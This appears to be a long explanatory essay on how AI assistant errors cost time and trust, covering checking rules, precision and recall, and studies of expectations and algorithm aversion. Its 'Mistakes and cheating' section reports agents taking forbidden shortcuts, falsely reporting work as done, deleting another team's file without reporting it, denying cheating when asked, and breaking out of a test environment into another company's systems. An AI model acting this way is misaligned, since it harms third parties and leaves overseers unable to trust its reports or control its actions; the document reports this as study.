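Now suppose that a missed error wastes 10,000 minutes, roughly a month's work. Delegating then takes about 45 minutes on average, nearly all of it lost to errors that slip past the check. Whether the owner should do the work personally depends on how careful the owner is. If the owner's error rate is 0.1%, working alone takes an average of 40 minutes, slightly less than delegating, but at 1% it takes 130. People tend to leave their own error rate out of this comparison.

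A better check can matter more than either error rate. If the owner spends ten minutes on a check that finds 95% of the assistant's errors, delegating takes about 23 minutes, well below the careful owner's 40.

Delegating can save time even when the assistant fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a research task would take a person three hours, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing it, as OpenAI estimated for its own agents. Describing the task takes ten minutes, and checking whether the agent succeeded takes another ten. If the person does the work alone after every failure, the average time is 10 + 10 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes instead of 180. The saving can quickly disappear if some failures look like successes or if the agent breaks something along the way.

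### Equal accuracy and unequal cost

So far, we have treated every error as equally serious. In practice, an assistant makes several kinds of error, and a single accuracy figure adds them together.

Suppose the owner tries two assistants on 100 clauses, ten of which are risky. One misses four of the risky clauses and raises no false alarms. The other finds all ten but also flags four harmless clauses. Both are 96% accurate. If the owner loses 240 minutes to each missed risk and spends ten minutes reading each false alarm, the first assistant's errors take up 960 minutes and the second's take up 40.

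The same prices show how readily an assistant should flag a clause. Flagging is worthwhile when the chance that the clause is risky exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 10/250, or 4%, so the owner should want the assistant to flag even clauses that are probably fine. If each flag set off a 40-hour renegotiation, the threshold would be 91%. It would rise because of what people do about a flag, even though the assistant's ability to recognise a risky clause is the same in both cases.

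Errors in dates and rules can also do more harm in one direction than the other. Until recently, an absentee voter in Minnesota needed a notary or a registered Minnesota voter as a witness. Now any adult US citizen will do. Chatbots in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues often gave the old rule, which might send a voter looking for a witness they didn't need. In Arizona, five of the six models gave the deadline for resolving a problem with a voter's signature as five business days after Election Day, when the law for 2026 allowed five calendar days. That put the deadline on Tuesday, 10 November, instead of Sunday, 8 November. The graders could class both errors as outdated, but a voter who relied on the Arizona answer could lose their vote, which is worse than an unnecessary search for a witness.

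Before building anything, designers can find out which errors users would accept. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) proposes a survey for this, which describes a system and gives its performance as counts. For example, an electricity monitor correctly reported eight of the ten times a household used its clothes dryer, but also reported the dryer twice when another appliance was running. Respondents say how acceptable they would find each of 16 combinations of precision (the share of the system's reports that are right) and recall (the share of real events that it reports).

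A statistical model then estimates how respondents weigh the two. The version that fitted best combines them as

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

People care only about recall when α is 0 and only about precision when it is 1. Kay and colleagues asked 24 people about a home alarm that reacted when it failed to recognise someone entering the house alone. α was 0.42 when the alarm texted the owner and 0.53 when it called the police. The table applies these weights to two imaginary alarms.

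| Alarm | Precision | Recall | Score if it texts the owner | Score if it calls the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never false, but misses half of intruders | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Catches every intruder, but half its alarms are false | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The two alarms would score equally on a standard measure that gives precision and recall the same weight. The people surveyed would prefer the second alarm if it sent texts and, by a small margin, the first if it called the police. The estimates are imprecise, and the preference for precision in the police version could be due to chance, but there is stronger evidence that preferences differ between the two versions.

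The survey is less convincing as a way to predict what people will accept in real life. Kay and colleagues tested it on 22 people who used weather apps. When it predicted how acceptable people found their own app's accuracy, it was off by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Predicting the typical rating for everyone would have been off by 1.09 points, so the survey added little. People were also more tolerant of the apps they used than of imaginary ones with the same accuracy. The method is probably most useful for comparing errors, such as whether a firm's staff would accept four needless flags to catch one more risky clause.

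People also set different standards for AI accuracy at work and in private life. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey in which 170 people rated how important accuracy was in the AI tools they used. For work, 24.1% chose "extremely important", compared with 8.8% for private life. The shares who chose either "very important" or "extremely important" were 67.0% for work and 32.9% for private life.

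We can't tell from these answers what error rate people would accept, because they were asked how important accuracy was and decided for themselves what "accurate" meant. The general pattern makes sense, because mistakes at work often affect other people and a person may have to answer for them. But the setting is only a rough guide to how serious an error is. A typo in an internal memo usually does little harm, while a wrong voting deadline in someone's private life could keep them from voting.

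### Which errors cost the most trust

An error can also lead people to use the assistant less. The size of the drop depends on how they react to the error, which may have little to do with the harm it caused.

More errors put people off, though perhaps less than they should. In an experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 2026), 577 US adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It got one, three or five of them wrong, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. The best strategy under these rules is to bid exactly what the chance is worth.

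The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the tool to perform as well as before and had cared only about average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Four extra errors lowered the bids by six cents, when the tool's record would have justified a drop of twenty. The participants who had seen the best performance undervalued the tool most. Some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to write the instructions for the new diagrams, and some may have done so to avoid losing money.

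Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage than errors on hard ones. They cite a 2022 study by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a model was less accurate when it made its mistakes on tasks labelled "easy". Raux and Dreyfuss reported a similar result in 2025. In the diagram experiment, however, people bid 23 cents after errors on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after errors on the most complex, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

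The studies may not conflict, because the earlier ones measured what people believed about accuracy, while the bids measured what people were willing to do. When Anthis and colleagues asked about beliefs, they too found that easy errors lowered expectations of AI slightly more. Their tool's failures were also simple to predict, and so to work around, because they all fell at one end of the difficulty range. Anthis and colleagues expect errors without such a clear pattern to reduce reliance more, but they haven't tested this yet.

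Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams did lead to lower bids than five on hard ones. People who follow the subject may already expect AI to make mistakes on simple tasks.

The evidence is clearer that the severity of an error matters, especially when the error is recent. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators or social media moderators. Each watched an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one severe or minor mistake, at the beginning, the end or a random point. The mistake was always a false alarm, because earlier work, including an experiment with a scheduling assistant, had found that people react differently to false alarms and misses.

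Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 2.72 when a severe mistake came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. The system's accuracy was the same in both cases. One participant wrote that the system had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one".

The effect was clear only in the military scenario. None of the reported comparisons among the social media groups was statistically significant. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed smaller effects. When the researchers left out the participants who had seen no mistake, severity and timing each still mattered, but the extra damage from a mistake that was both severe and late was no longer significant.

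Differences in study design may explain why this result differs from that of Nourani and colleagues, whose participants gave more weight to what they saw first. Freel and colleagues asked for ratings straight after the last image, when a final mistake was fresh and no later successes could offset it. Nourani's participants were learning over a longer session which kinds of work a system did well. A late mistake may lower trust temporarily, while early experience may shape what people think the tool is for. Neither experiment followed people for long enough to test this.

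An error can reduce trust only if people notice it. A severe false alarm on a screen immediately reduces trust in the system, even in an experiment where it harms nobody. If officials reject the Arizona voter's ballot, the voter may never connect the loss with the chatbot and may ask it again at the next election. Users' annoyance is therefore a poor measure of the harm errors do, and a firm that counts complaints will hear about many typos but can miss serious errors that users never noticed.

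### Mistakes and cheating

All the errors so far could be honest mistakes, in which the assistant attempts its task and gets something wrong. But agents sometimes take forbidden shortcuts or report that they have finished work they haven't done. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), classifies behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing what the model intended.

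Some AI models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. These rates won't carry over exactly to a particular firm's work, but the differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model.

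One of Gray Swan's test cases shows why this behaviour can do more harm than a mistake. As Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This harmed people who hadn't delegated anything. Without a report, they would have had to discover the loss and work out its cause themselves.

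In the checking rule, cheating mainly lowers d, because a shortcut often produces exactly what the person looks at, such as a passing test or a message that the job is done, whereas an honest mistake is no more likely to occur there than anywhere else. Suppose the check consists mostly of reading the agent's own account, so that d falls from 0.8 to 0.2. If p is 2% and a missed error wastes 240 minutes, the check then saves less than one minute on average, down from 3.8. This doesn't mean that less checking is needed, since the expected time lost to errors, leaving aside the time spent checking, has risen from about one minute to almost four. The person needs to check the files directly or should reconsider whether to delegate the task.

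Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported in July 2026 on AISI's security tests of five leading models. When testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, less than half the time the models admitted that their behaviour was wrong. AISI used another model to detect the cheating and warns that it may have missed some cases, so its counts are minimum estimates.

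Cheating is also stronger evidence about the rest of an assistant's work than a slip is. A wrong date in one contract is weak evidence about the next. But an agent that has once reported unfinished work as finished may have done so before, so some of the successes in the owner's tally could be unnoticed failures. If so, the estimate of p was too low from the start. A false report may be harder to repair than a mistake because correcting one file doesn't settle the doubt about the others.

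Cheating on minor tasks may be a warning about more serious ones. Cawley (2026) quotes that view in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. It also recalls an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security test. An owner who catches an agent faking a trivial result should therefore judge the risk by the most damaging thing the agent has permission to do, and review the earlier work that nobody checked.

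## How high expectations make a mistake cost more

The checking rule counts a mistake as equally harmful whoever receives it, but part of the harm depends on what the person expected. Suppose an assistant's contract summaries give two owners the same wrong notice period, and the first owner expected occasional mistakes while the second expected none. The second owner is likely to be more disappointed, has more reason to conclude that the assistant is broken, and is less likely to have checked the summary against the contract.

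Disappointment, inference and less checking are easy to confuse because they all leave an owner with higher expectations worse off. Disappointment changes how satisfied the owner is with the assistant, inference changes how many errors the owner expects from it in future, and less checking changes how much damage the error does. An experiment can show one of these effects without showing the others.

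### Disappointment

According to expectation confirmation theory, from consumer research, people judge a result partly by comparing it with what they expected. A plain hotel room can please a guest who expected a hostel and annoy one who expected a suite. Falling short of expectations also tends to affect people's judgment more than exceeding them by the same amount.

A simple score shows what follows. Let A be the share of answers that the assistant gets right and E the share that the user expected. The score starts at A, then rises by any gain over E or falls by twice any shortfall:

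score = A + (A − E) when A is at least E

score = A − 2 × (E − A) when A is below E

The doubling is only for illustration. An assistant that is right 85% of the time scores 0.65 with a user who expected 95%, and 0.95 with one who expected 75%. The table also shows the scores when the assistant makes one more error in every twenty answers, which lowers its accuracy from 85% to 80%.

| User expected | Score at 85% | Score at 80% | Drop |
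|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

High expectations here lower the satisfaction score at any given accuracy and make the drop from the extra error 50% larger. If shortfalls and gains counted equally, the extra error would lower every user's score by 0.10. The demanding user would still be less satisfied at any given accuracy, but would not lose more from any one mistake. So if disappointment is the cause, a mistake can lower satisfaction more when expectations are high only if shortfalls count more than gains.

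### One error as evidence

An error is also evidence about the assistant. Suppose a user believes that assistants come in two kinds: sound ones, which err 1% of the time, and faulty ones, which err 30% of the time. The user is 95% sure that this one is sound, so the odds that it is faulty are 1 to 19. The error rate they expect is the average of the two rates, weighted by those odds:

(19 × 1% + 1 × 30%) / 20 ≈ 2.5%

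Then the assistant makes a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. A faulty assistant is 30 times as likely to err as a sound one, so the odds become 30 to 19. The user should now think it more likely than not that the assistant is faulty, and the expected error rate jumps:

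(19 × 1% + 30 × 30%) / 49 ≈ 18.8%

Another user is just as sure that the assistant is sound, but thinks a sound assistant errs 10% of the time. This user thinks a mistake is only three times as likely from a faulty assistant as from a sound one, so seeing one changes their opinion of the assistant very little.

| Error rate of a sound assistant | Expected errors before | Chance it is faulty, after one error | Expected errors after |
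|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 61% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 11% | 14% | 12.7% |

The user who initially thought more highly of the assistant ends up thinking less of it than the other user does. That reaction is reasonable if a good assistant hardly ever errs and every other assistant is faulty, but this belief is the problem. Someone who assumes only these two kinds exist will eventually classify any assistant that errs more than about 9% of the time as faulty, and will then expect an assistant with a 10% error rate to err 30% of the time.

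Ten correct answers in a row would bring the error rate the user expects back to about where it started, but a user who has given up on the assistant won't see those answers.

This mechanism fails when a high expectation rests on long experience. In the Beta model, an owner with a tally of 99 successes and one failure, weighted equally, expects an error rate of 1%. One more failure raises it to 2/101, or about 2%, which the owner would hardly notice. For someone with the same 1% expectation but a tenth of the evidence, a tally of 9.9 successes and 0.1 failures, the same failure raises the expected error rate to 10%.

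In general, one failure lowers trust by

T / (n + 1)

where T is the level of trust beforehand and n is the size of the tally. With the same amount of evidence, a person whose trust is at 0.99 loses only about a third more than one at 0.75. Cutting the evidence to a tenth makes the loss about nine times as large. An owner who got their high opinion from an advertisement is therefore much more exposed than one who got it from three years of contracts.

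### Less checking

High expectations can also make an error more damaging before it happens. Suppose an assistant produces 100 outputs, five of them wrong. Checking an output takes two minutes and always finds any error. A caught error takes up five minutes and a missed one 240. If the user picks outputs to check at random, the average times in minutes are as follows.

| Share checked | Time spent checking | Caught errors | Missed errors | Total |
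|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 25 | 0 | 225 |
| 80% | 160 | 20 | 240 | 420 |
| 20% | 40 | 5 | 960 | 1,005 |

A user who checks 20% of the outputs spends two fewer hours checking than one who checks 80%, but loses twelve more hours to missed errors. Excluding checking time, the more careful user loses an average of 52 minutes per error and the less careful one loses 193.

This can happen without either user being disappointed or changing their mind about the assistant, and even if both follow the checking rule correctly. With these times, checking saves time on average whenever the error rate is above about 0.85%. A user who believes the rate is 0.5% will sensibly skip every check and lose 1,200 minutes to errors instead of the expected 120.

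The harm from light checking also stays hidden for a while. Someone who checks 20 of 100 outputs will find one error on average. If they divide that error by 100 instead of 20, the assistant's error rate seems to be 1% rather than 5%, and their expectations stay high until the missed errors come to light.

Researchers call poor monitoring of a machine complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) notes that investigators have cited it as a factor in numerous major transport and medical incidents. Two other findings also suggest that high expectations make mistakes more harmful. The review mentioned earlier found more careless errors with constantly accurate aids, and Onnasch and colleagues, cited in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, found that errors have the most severe consequences in the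 most highly automated systems. But highly automated systems also leave people with less to do and less practice at doing it, so this finding is only indirect evidence that expectations are to blame.

### Changing the promise but not the assistant

The cleanest way to study expectations is to describe the same assistant differently to different people. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) did this with 260 people, who planned a holiday by chatting with what they thought was an AI agent. A hidden person wrote the replies, which kept the agent's performance at a human level. Before the chat, each participant read a metaphor for the agent. Some metaphors, such as a shrewd executive, suggested high competence, and others, such as a toddler, suggested low competence. The people writing the replies didn't know which metaphor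 the participant had read.

Participants found the agent easier to use, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the metaphor had implied little competence. In a follow-up study, willingness to adopt the agent fell rapidly as the implied competence rose. These results are good evidence for disappointment. They are hard to explain by participants checking less, because everyone had the same task and the same quality of help.

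The opposite result was also plausible. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so praising an agent should improve their experience of it. Khadpe and colleagues found this effect for warmth: participants viewed an agent more positively and talked with it longer when the metaphor used to describe it suggested that it was friendly. People may find it easier to keep believing that an agent is friendly than that it is brilliant, because a failed request is obvious.

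Khadpe and colleagues' result matches the lower scores in the disappointment table. However, they didn't plant any errors, so their result can't show whether a mistake also causes a larger drop.

Numerical claims about accuracy seem to work differently. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found in randomised experiments that people's trust in a predictive model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. A high stated accuracy raised trust at first, but the advantage shrank when people experienced a lower one, according to the summary in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023). This fits the inference explanation, because people rely less on a claim as they gather their own evidence. Strong disappointment would have made the high claim a disadvantage, as it did for Khadpe's agents.

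*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a more recent study of shoppers, led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest. After interviewing 25 consumers who had encountered AI errors while shopping, the researchers asked 590 people in 15 European countries to read a short scenario in which an AI assistant gave either an accurate product recommendation or an invented one. People who read the invented recommendation scored 4.48 on a measure of how far the assistant had violated their expectations, compared with 2.18 for those who read the accurate one.

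The researchers then modelled how violated expectations might lead to other reactions. People who felt more strongly that the assistant had violated their expectations reported more scepticism and checking, and thought it less competent. They also adjusted their trust more, and those who adjusted it most were least willing to keep using the assistant or buy the product. Once the model included the change in trust, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on people's intentions.

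This sequence runs from disappointment to inference, but the study is weak evidence that high expectations cause the loss. The researchers varied whether the advice was right but did not vary what people expected beforehand. Almost anyone who reads about an assistant inventing a product detail will say it fell short. The participants also reacted to a story and reported their intentions instead of making purchases. The extra checking works against the third mechanism, because a user who starts checking after one bad answer will lose less from the next.

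### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known evidence that people judge machines harshly for errors predates the spread of language models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between human forecasts and those of a statistical model. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used real application data to predict how successful business students had been. Beforehand, one group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, another made 15 forecasts of its own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

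Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast that came close enough. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had watched the model were much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 2.49 among people who had watched it and 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Making forecasts and seeing the results didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

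Across the five studies, 741 people saw the model and a human forecast the same cases. Of these, 83% saw the model do better than the human, but the group was still among the least likely to choose the model.

Expectations had been high. In a later study, 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. Yet in a smaller study of the same task, people who had watched the model didn't report disappointment. They rated its performance against their expectations at 2.99, almost exactly the midpoint between "much worse" and "much better". They may have forgotten their original expectations, since the question came at the end.

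Dietvorst and colleagues favour the explanation that people learn that a model is bad from its mistakes more quickly than they learn the same about a human, but their own figures complicate this. People who had watched the model expected it to place about 15 states correctly instead of 30. People who had made their own forecasts cut their expectations of themselves just as sharply, from 17 states to eight. They seem to have learned similar amounts about both, yet only their confidence in the model clearly fell. Some of the aversion may therefore come from people judging the model more harshly on the same evidence.

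The studies varied whether people saw the model err, not how much they had expected of it. They show that seeing errors made people less willing to use a superior algorithm, but not that people with lower expectations would have minded less. The task also matters, because nobody can predict a student's career exactly, while the question of whether a contract gives ninety days' notice has a definite answer.

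Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the true weight. The experimenters told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

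weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from the algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. At those weights, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the same advice from people. Even 0.45 was too low, because averaging one's guess with a single stranger's, a weight of 0.5, usually improves accuracy, and this advice was the average of 415 people's guesses.

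The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm err, and Logg and colleagues note that Dietvorst's participants also tended to choose the algorithm when they hadn't seen it perform. Both results make sense if people start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. People might treat language models the same way, since they defer to them so readily at first. But Logg and colleagues found that people favored the algorithm less when they had to choose between it and their own judgment, and when they were experienced forecasters, so the starting opinion isn't always high.

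### The perfect automation schema

The idea that people expect perfection from machines is older than both papers. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) traces it to 2002 work by Dzindolet and colleagues on finding targets in images, and to a later review by Madhavan and Wiegmann. On this account, people know that other people make mistakes but expect machines to make none, so they trust a machine more than a person at first, and less after both have failed. Researchers call this set of prior beliefs the perfect automation schema.

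If the schema exists, some people should hold it more strongly than others. To test this, Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, wrote a questionnaire that separately measures high expectations of how well machines perform and all-or-none thinking, the view that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all.

High expectations and all-or-none thinking were largely unrelated. In Merritt's two studies, people worked with imperfect aids, and those who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the errors, while those with high expectations did not.

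This is what the worked example of inference would suggest, though it fits poorly with the simple claim that higher expectations make a mistake more damaging. In that example, the 2.5% expectation did less damage than the belief that an assistant is either nearly perfect or broken. A person can expect a great deal of an assistant and still accept that a good one sometimes makes mistakes.

Later results have been mixed. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues noted that the items in Merritt's questionnaire weren't very consistent with one another, which makes a person's score unreliable. Their new version was more consistent but predicted trust only about as well as the original. In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of robots that assess threats, all-or-none thinking was again correlated with lower trust. The correlation was with the overall level of trust, not with a fall in trust after an error.

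High expectations did matter in a baggage-screening experiment that came closer to isolating the cause. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with an aid whose reliability varied. Those who initially expected automation to be trustworthy reacted more strongly than other participants, both when the aid got worse and when it got better. This difference disappeared when the experimenters led people to blame the aid's errors on something outside it.

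Both details favour the explanation that people are making an inference about the aid, rather than just being easily disappointed. Someone who was merely easily disappointed would have no reason to respond more to improvements. Disappointment should also persist when something outside the aid caused the error, because the result still fell short, but such an error is poor evidence that the aid is bad. If the assistant made a mistake because a coffee stain on the contract hid the notice period, the owner has learned little about the assistant.

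### When a human colleague makes the same mistake

The schema also predicts that people will forgive a human colleague more readily than a machine. Rieger and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with about 300 people each. Participants assessed loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers of chemicals, with recommendations from an AI, a conventional decision-support program or an experienced colleague. The instructions described all three as equally reliable, at more than 90%. Half the participants saw ten correct recommendations. For the other half, the seventh was obviously wrong, such as approving a full loan for someone with no job and large debts.

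Participants then rated their trust from 0 to 100.

| Task | Experienced colleague | AI | Decision-support program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-rays | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical containers | 79 | 67 | 67 |

People trusted the human more than the machines in every task, even when they had seen no mistakes. A mistake generally lowered trust, but by about as much for the human as for the machines. Rieger and colleagues call this an imperfect automation schema. A follow-up, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues' *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, suggests that earlier studies found the reverse because many of them hadn't presented the human as an expert. In the follow-up, people trusted an AI less than a human expert but more than a human novice, and a mistake again lowered trust in all three by about the same amount.

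These results count against the idea that trust in machines starts higher and then falls further. They also don't support the disappointment or inference explanations in their simplest forms, since the expert started with more trust but didn't lose more of it. However, the experiments had only about 45 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in forgiveness.

Rieger and colleagues also excluded the 77 participants who followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, about one in six of those who received it, because the researchers couldn't tell excessive trust from inattention. That is a reasonable precaution in a study of forgiveness, but it removed the people to whom the error mattered most. If some of them had stopped checking because they trusted their colleague or program, the third mechanism was at work and the analysis couldn't detect it.

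Recent results on forgiveness are mixed. In *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the US Air Force, Alarcon (2021) found that robot partners lost more perceived trustworthiness than human partners did after letting people down. The difference depended on the kind of failure, and failures of ability had much stronger effects than failures of goodwill or honesty. Perhaps people see a robot's poor performance as a fixed limit and a person's as a temporary lapse. If so, they are again making an inference, treating the same error as better evidence about a machine than about a human.

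### A severe failure after a mild one

People also form expectations during the work itself, sometimes of failure. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six picture puzzles with a robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper, put a triangle where another piece belonged, or failed to pick up a piece and carried on as though it had. It failed in a different way each time for 36 participants and repeated the same failure for the other 18.

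Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which went smoothly, and 5.69 after the first failure. Participants regarded freezing as mild and the other two failures as severe, and severe failures lowered trust much more. Trust after a failure was also lower if the previous failure had been mild than if it had been severe. Tabatabaei and colleagues attribute this to violated expectations, because a robot that has only paused briefly still seems basically sound, so a botched placement comes as a shock.

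Their data don't quite establish their conclusion that a severe failure does extra damage when it follows a mild one. The severity of the current failure and of the previous one each had a significant effect, but the interaction between the two was not significant (p = 0.19). With so few participants, that test was unlikely to detect anything but a large effect. The result leans towards disappointment as the explanation but doesn't rule out inference, because people could also take a pause followed by a botched placement as evidence that the robot is getting worse.

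The comparison between repeated and varied failures gives more direct evidence of what people infer from mistakes. A robot that keeps dropping pieces may have a faulty gripper, whereas one that freezes, then misplaces a piece, then drops one seems to have something wrong throughout. Participants rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure was of a new kind, but this difference was gone by the third failure. Trust never differed significantly between repeated and varied failures.

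### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments varied what people expected of a language-model assistant, then showed everyone the same errors and measured their effects. Khadpe and colleagues came closest, but they used a human in place of the model and didn't plant any errors.

The experimenters could set different expectations without lying. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of questions right on short contracts and 75% on long ones. They could tell half of the participants the first figure and half the second, then give everyone the same mixture of contracts. Every participant has to receive a figure, because a group without one would differ from the others in more than its expectations. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), where people tried to detect deception, stating any accuracy raised trust compared with stating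 none, even when the figure was 50%. The experimenters should also ask participants what they expect before they start, since some won't believe the figure.

The summaries should be saved copies, because a live model might err for one participant and not for another. Half of each group would see a set of summaries with a serious error, and the other half would see the same set without the error. The effect of the error is the difference between those halves. The claim is that this difference will be larger among people who expected 95%. Comparing only the people who saw the error would mix up its effect with the general effect of a high promise.

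Three additions would separate the mechanisms:

- To measure inference, participants estimate how many of the next 100 answers will be wrong, before and after the error. Some learn that an unreadable scan caused it. If high expectations hurt through inference, this excuse should remove most of the extra cost, and if they hurt through disappointment it shouldn't.
- To test whether experience protects people, some participants watch the assistant answer 100 questions correctly before the error, while others only read that it is accurate.
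- To isolate less checking, half of the participants decide for themselves which summaries to check and the other half must check them all. Any extra cost that disappears when everyone has to check came from checking too little.

Less checking could also hide the other two effects, because people who expect 95% may not notice the error. The experimenters would have to record the damage, then point out the error to everyone, and only then ask about satisfaction and trust.

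Such a test would need many more people than the 54 in the robot study, because a difference between two drops is harder to detect than a single drop of the same size. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 and each person gives one rating, a study needs about 500 participants for the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop after an error. It needs about 2,000 for the same chance of detecting that the drop is five points larger in one group than in the other.

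The test should also run for several weeks. In a single session, people keep working with the assistant because the experiment requires it, and a few correct answers may restore their opinion of it. At work they are free to stop using it, and those who stop after the first bad error won't see the correct answers that might have changed their minds.

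## Setting expectations before use and in each answer

If an exaggerated expectation makes a mistake more damaging, it helps to correct it before the mistake happens. The people who build or deploy an assistant can do this before anyone uses it by describing how accurate it is or where it tends to fail. After that, each answer also sets an expectation by how sure it sounds.

### Describing the assistant before first use

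In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested three ways of introducing a scheduling assistant to users. The assistant, which predates today's language models, highlighted meeting requests in emails, and users could click a highlight for a shortcut to their calendar. In a pre-test, people expected it to work about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that most users would be disappointed.

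They built two versions. Both handled ten of 20 emails correctly, but one mostly raised false alarms and the other mostly missed requests.

| | False-alarm version | Missed-request version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests found | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Missed requests | 2 | 8 |
| Precision | 38% | 71% |
| Recall | 71% | 38% |

The first introduction was a gauge showing 50% accuracy. The second gave four example sentences with the assistant's decision on each, one of them apparently wrong. The third was a slider for choosing between fewer detections, with some requests missed, and more detections, with some false alarms.

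In a first study, which analysed data from 116 people, each introduction had the intended effect. People who saw the gauge, which read "50%", expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% among those who didn't see it. The gauge therefore corrected only part of the misjudgment. The examples made people feel that they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control.

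In a second study, 325 people each used one of the two versions to deal with the 20 emails. They were more willing to accept the false-alarm version, which scored 5.65 out of 7 on questions such as whether they would use or recommend it, compared with 5.12 for the version that missed requests. People also thought the false-alarm version was more accurate, at about 71% compared with 58%.

Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because designers commonly believed that false alarms did more harm to the user's experience. They suggest that false alarms were easier to recover from, since a user can ignore a needless highlight but has to read the email more carefully and schedule the meeting by hand when the system misses a request. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and another possible cause is the number of real requests in the table. People with the false-alarm version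 had seven to deal with, while the others had 13 and so may have had more work.

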